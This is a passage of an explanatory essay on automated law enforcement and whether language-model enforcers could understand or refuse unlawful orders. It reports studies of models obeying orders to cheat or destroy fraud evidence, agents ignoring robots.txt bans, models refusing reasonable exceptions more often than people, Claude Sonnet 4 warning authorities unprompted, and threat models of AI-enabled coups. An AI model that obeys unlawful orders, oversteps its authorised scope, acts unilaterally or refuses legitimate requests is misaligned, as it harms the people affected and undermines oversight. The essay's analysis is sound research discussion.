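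Maryland has restricted police facial recognition since October 2024. Officers may use it only when investigating certain crimes, and they need independently obtained evidence in addition to a match to identify someone or establish probable cause. Detroit accepted a similar restriction in 2024 when it settled Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match followed directly by a photo line-up. This rule is more precise than the AI Act's ban on relying "solely" on a match, because it covers the shortcut the detectives took.

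### Do public registers help?

A register of algorithms, a public list describing the systems an authority uses, could reveal the rule engines that AI laws do not cover. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the register of an unnamed Dutch city. It listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. One was a rule engine that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare, which the register classed as high-risk despite its simple technology.

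The register entry described the system's data, the laws it applied, the caseworker's role and how to complain. De Troya and colleagues then asked eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map how the system worked in practice. Together they identified hazards that the register did not reveal, such as a decline in the system's performance and people's inability to contest wrongful decisions. The study had only eight participants, none of them developers or benefit claimants, so it can't show how often such hazards are missing from registers.

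Ordinary claimants may not be the best audience for a register. Earlier research cited in the study found that entries often contain too little information to be useful or are too technical for the public, and Rotterdam's auditors concluded that it wasn't clear whom the city's register was for. Journalists, ombudsmen and advocacy groups are better able to use one. Registers can also have a "disciplinary effect" on the authority, because officials have to find out which systems they run before they can list them.

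Public registers of algorithms are useful only if officials fill them in honestly. Amsterdam's entry for its fraud model claimed advantages before the city had the pilot results. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed, in the information they must publish, that they automated decisions, and none had published a policy on it. Some of the others may not have been using their authority. In Britain, Big Brother Watch's *Suspicion by Design* accuses the welfare department of refusing to publish required details of its algorithms.

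### Do the rules go too far, or not far enough?

The case against strict rules is strongest for live facial recognition. The EU's limits would have prevented many of London's deployments in 2026, which produced very few known errors, and some people wanted by the police would have stayed free. But the police scanned millions of faces to find them, and the limits are also meant to protect people who were never on a watchlist. A legislature could reasonably prefer either outcome, but it should make that choice itself instead of leaving it to police policy.

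Strict rules on automation can also leave worse human decisions in place. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, and a ban on scoring would not have corrected that. Chaney, who wants tougher safeguards, accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than officials, leaving them more time for difficult cases. Requiring someone to examine every clear photograph of a speeding car would take staff away from appeals, where a driver may have an explanation that a photograph could not show.

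The more serious problem is that many of the rules depend on whether software learns from data, which makes little difference to someone who receives a false debt. The law should instead require more evidence as the consequence becomes heavier and the machine's inference becomes weaker. A calibrated camera's photograph of a speeding car is direct evidence of the offence, so a modest automatic fine with an easy appeal may be enough. A mismatch between two databases is weaker evidence, and an agency should have to verify it before demanding money or alleging fraud.

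## Would it help if the enforcing system understood its orders?

When an agency has an official verify a mismatch, the official adds judgment that the software lacks. Robodebt's program averaged Ms H's pay across a whole year even though the department held a note of the day she left her job. A rule engine applies its conditions to whatever data it receives and has no representation of the rule's purpose. A large language model can read the note, the statute and a letter of explanation, so in principle it could supply some of that judgment.

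In this section, understanding an order depends on what a system can do with it and doesn't require consciousness. The early programs lacked three abilities. They could not recognise a case that the rule's writers had not foreseen, such as a student who had lost touch with the father whose income counted against her grant. They could not recognise an unlawful instruction, since Robodebt's code contained the averaging rule but not the Act that the rule broke. And they could not recognise a reason to stop. MiDAS kept issuing fraud findings while large numbers of people left its questionnaires unanswered, which might have made a clerk wonder whether the messages were arriving.

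### Does a model apply a rule the same way each time?

A rule engine at least gives two people with the same facts the same result. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so an agency that adopted one could lose that advantage. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 difficult legal disputes to leading models, 20 times each. The most consistent model contradicted itself about which side should win on 10.6% of the questions, and the least consistent did so on 50.4%. Lawyers would disagree about many of these disputes too, but a claimant's benefit shouldn't depend on which run of the program she gets.

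Newer models are more consistent when given the same request again. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models judge Korean support conversations against written criteria, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When each model received the same request three times, five of the six scored 0.85 or more. Models from different companies agreed much less, scoring 0.71 with the criteria in English and 0.55 with them in Korean. Both figures rose when the models wrote out their reasons first, but the gap remained. An agency's choice of supplier would therefore decide some cases, much as the choice among 52 programmers decided how many speeding tickets one drive produced.

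Laws also contain many rules that apply together. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that models reached different verdicts when they judged a case against a whole set of rules than when they applied the rules one by one. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' judgments about the ordinary meaning of legal language changed with how the question was asked. An agency could get steadier answers by always using the same wording, but whoever chose that wording would then be making law, as the designers of earlier systems did.

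### The letter, the purpose and the exception

A restaurant bans dogs because noisy pets disturb the customers. A guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot does the reverse. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people and language models whether the customers in stories like these had broken the rule. People and models both weighed the text and the purpose, and their judgments were similar.

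The models might have been repeating published answers, so the researchers wrote new stories after the models' training data ended. The models' answers still matched people's. People unexpectedly gave the text a little less weight in the new stories, and so did the models, which is hard to explain by memorization. This is good evidence that a model can take account of a rule's purpose, at least when someone states it.

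Models were far more rigid when they had to act. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and 13 models a policy and a case that fell outside it. When a family's income was one dollar over the welfare limit, about 79% of the people approved the benefits, while the models mostly refused. In another case, 83% of the people would have driven through a red light to help someone who had fainted ahead. The models were somewhat more flexible about traffic, but across nearly all the scenarios they refused more often than people did.

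The difference may come from the task. Nunes and colleagues stated the purpose and asked for an opinion about someone else's conduct, whereas DiSorbo and colleagues stated only the policy and asked for a decision. Training on just 50 human explanations also moved the decisions of OpenAI's models closer to people's, even in unrelated scenarios.

Matching people is not always the right goal, however. A caseworker who pays a family more than the legal limit is breaking the law, even out of kindness, and the Florida speeding tickets showed how unequally officials can grant leniency. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges did the opposite. Few people would want sympathy for a defendant to settle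 a case, but the freedom to depart from precedent also lets a judge avoid an unjust result. An enforcement system could leave that freedom with people if it reliably detected unusual cases and referred them to a person.

Noticing that an exception may apply is hard because people seldom describe their situation in the law's terms. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* included 36 cases in which a client mentioned the circumstances for an exception only indirectly. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts in these cases followed the literal reading. A benefit claimant who writes that she "went back to Mum's in November" may be explaining why a year's average is wrong, and some models would probably miss it.

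### Do models refuse unlawful instructions?

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI models respond to orders to cheat. Some participants wrote instructions for reporting die rolls, where higher numbers earned more money. Other people, or models, then received the instructions, and the human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, 42% of people and 93% of models obeyed fully dishonest requests. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%.

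The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the instructions. Such a ban works only if someone has foreseen the particular misconduct, which an agency giving an unlawful order is unlikely to do. However, the stakes were only a few cents, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

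*I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports a more serious test, in which a fictional chief executive tells a company's AI agent to destroy evidence of fraud and violence. Each model went through the scenario ten times.

| Model | Refusals in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 each |
| Grok-4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 1 |
| Amazon Nova 2 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0 |

In some runs, Nova 2 described the act as criminal in its written reasoning and then deleted the messages anyway. So a model can identify an unlawful order and still obey it. Refusal depends on how the developer trained the model, and an agency that wanted obedience could choose a model that obeys.

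### Noticing a reason to stop

Sometimes nobody orders a system to break a rule, and there is a warning against it where the system is working. Many websites forbid automated copying in their terms of use, or in a file called robots.txt that lists pages that programs should leave alone. *ScrapeBench* (2026) gave tasks on such sites to six AI agents, which ran on models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions were worded neutrally, the agents respected the bans less than 5% of the time.

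A penalty can make some models comply, but their compliance can also depend on wording. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Grok complied at least 92% of the time when the text said a regulator "expects" something, whatever the penalty. When the regulator only "recommends" it, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 100% as enforcement became stricter. Treating a recommendation as optional is reasonable. But Gemini's compliance also differed by 36 percentage points depending on whether the text called a medium-sized penalty a "fine" or a "charge", as if a charge were the price of breaking the rule. GPT-OSS complied in every run under all seven verbs tested.

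These experiments are all short and test single cases. They can't show whether a language model would do what Robodebt needed, which was to look across thousands of cases, see that reassessments kept shrinking the debts, and suspend the process.

### From police reports to wider plans

Enforcement agencies have begun by using language models for paperwork. Since 2024 the American company Axon has sold police forces Draft One, which uses a language model to draft an officer's report from body-camera audio. The officer must check and sign the report. Axon has advertised large time savings, but Adams and colleagues (2024) found none in a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire. A prosecutor may rely heavily on the report, although the program doesn't decide who is guilty.

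The evidence for broader plans is mainly statements of intent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites an unnamed US official who told the Washington Post in February 2025 that the end goal was to replace the government's human workforce with machines. That statement doesn't establish that any agency lets a language model impose penalties.

### Officials who can refuse

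Rulers depend on other people to collect taxes, search houses and guard prisons. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that this dependence limits even dictators. Soldiers can refuse to join a coup, and civil servants can resign or tell a journalist, so a ruler has to give orders that enough people will carry out. If machines did the work and obeyed one person, that limit would disappear. Strikes would also lose much of their force, because machines could replace the strikers.

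Their report concerns AI much more capable than today's, but simple software has already left some enforcers unable to object. The guards who enforced Zhengzhou's false red health codes didn't know about the order behind them, so they could not object to it. Xinjiang's platform, by contrast, still depended on officers, some of whom spared people.

But human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. The next official in line carried out the order, and a federal judge later ruled the dismissal illegal. Most officials who ran Robodebt did not refuse either, and officers in Xinjiang risked detention if they seemed disloyal. In the die-roll experiment, two in five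 people cheated when asked to, for a small bonus.

Even so, a few refusals can be enough. The departures in 1973 caused a public outcry, and Nixon soon had to accept another prosecutor. Suppose each of 1,000 officers has a 1% chance of exposing an unlawful order, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

If 1,000 copies of one model replace the officers and all respond alike, the chance stays near 1%. Real officers influence one another, so the difference is smaller in practice, but a police force still has more independent moral judgment than a fleet of identical machines. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough of it to stage a coup.

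### Machines that put the law first

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building machines that can refuse orders. They call an agent that serves its user by any means, legal or not, an "AI henchman". It would obey the law only when getting caught would do its user too much harm. A law-following AI would also be loyal to its user, but it would refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal methods of carrying out legal ones.

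O'Keefe and colleagues want this built in beforehand because punishment afterwards works badly on machines. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner would have nobody to sue under American civil rights law, since the machine is not a person and the state may be immune. The medical staff would not be liable either, because the machine had deceived them. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless the agents had proved rigorously law-abiding.

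They favor the law over moral principles because elected legislatures make laws and courts settle their meaning, whereas an AI company's staff would choose the principles. They accept that no current training method guarantees obedience to either.

A law-following system that had read the Social Security Act might have helped with Robodebt, because it could have objected to averaging at every debt, as government lawyers had. But the officials who misled colleagues and the Ombudsman could have given it the same false assurances. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems usually have less context than people and are easier to fool.

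In Xinjiang the authorities could change the law or declare their actions lawful, so a machine that accepted their claims about what was lawful would have given people little protection.

### Who decides which orders are unlawful?

In the Dutch childcare case, a machine that followed the law would have kept reclaiming the full benefit until October 2019, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until then.

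Language models may also favor broad or narrow readings of rules without anyone choosing this. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most models read rules broadly by default, but the tendency varied with the model and the rule. A broad reading applies a rule to more people, which restricts them if the rule is a ban and protects them if it is a right.

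Supporters of the idea have raised similar difficulties. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions about whether such a system should follow a law's text or its purpose, and how strictly. Perfect obedience could revive rules that nobody expected to be applied in full, as Fresno's watering fines did. A system might also learn to associate men with violent crime and refuse a man a request that it would grant a woman.

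These objections are strongest in doubtful cases. A machine could refuse a plainly illegal order, such as forging a doctor's note, and suspend a disputed one until a court or an independent inspector had ruled on it. The ruling must come from outside the agency, or the official who gave the order could simply approve it. Delay would be harmful if the order was lawful and urgent, so the inspector would need to answer quickly.

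A machine with judgment may also do more than refuse. In *I must delete the evidence*, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities. That was arguably admirable in a story where the crime was real, but the same behaviour could expose an innocent person's file if the machine had misread the situation. In a welfare office, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope might search bank records nobody had asked it to open. A machine that can decline orders should therefore have no power to investigate or punish on its own initiative.

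### Orders made for one person and one moment

Most early systems enforced rules that required checking only a number, such as a speed, or a match, such as a name on two lists. Software that can read ordinary language could enforce far vaguer rules against far more of what people write and do. *AI and Microdirectives* (2023), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney published on Schneier on Security, describes one form this might take. A microdirective, a term from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, is a machine-made instruction for one person on exactly what the law requires in one situation, such as how fast to drive on a particular stretch of road on a particular morning.

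Schneier and Penney see an early example in the copyright notices that automated programs send to websites and their users. Each notice tells the recipient to remove a particular piece of content or prove that it is lawful. Moscow's quarantine app, which suddenly demanded selfies from its users, came close to being another example.

Microdirectives could be fairer than a fine that arrives weeks later, because they tell people what to do before they break a rule. They could also allow for circumstances, for example by letting a driver on the way to hospital exceed the usual speed limit. But a system can tailor orders only if it watches people constantly, and it would record every order they ignored as evidence against them. Schneier and Penney add that personal legal warnings discourage people from speaking and acting freely, and that the individual orders could add up to a body of law too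 large for anyone to read.

Language models are inconsistent, which makes this worse. Two neighbours might receive different orders and be unable to tell whether their circumstances differed or only the wording of a prompt. A driver also cannot appeal against an instruction that expires in ten seconds.

Schneier and Penney would ban some of the surveillance behind such systems, require the software to be explainable, and allow personalised enforcement only where it does not threaten basic freedoms. An agency could also send the messages only as advice. Published law would still define the offence, and ignoring the advice would not count against anyone. A person who followed it in good faith would have a complete defence if the advice was wrong.
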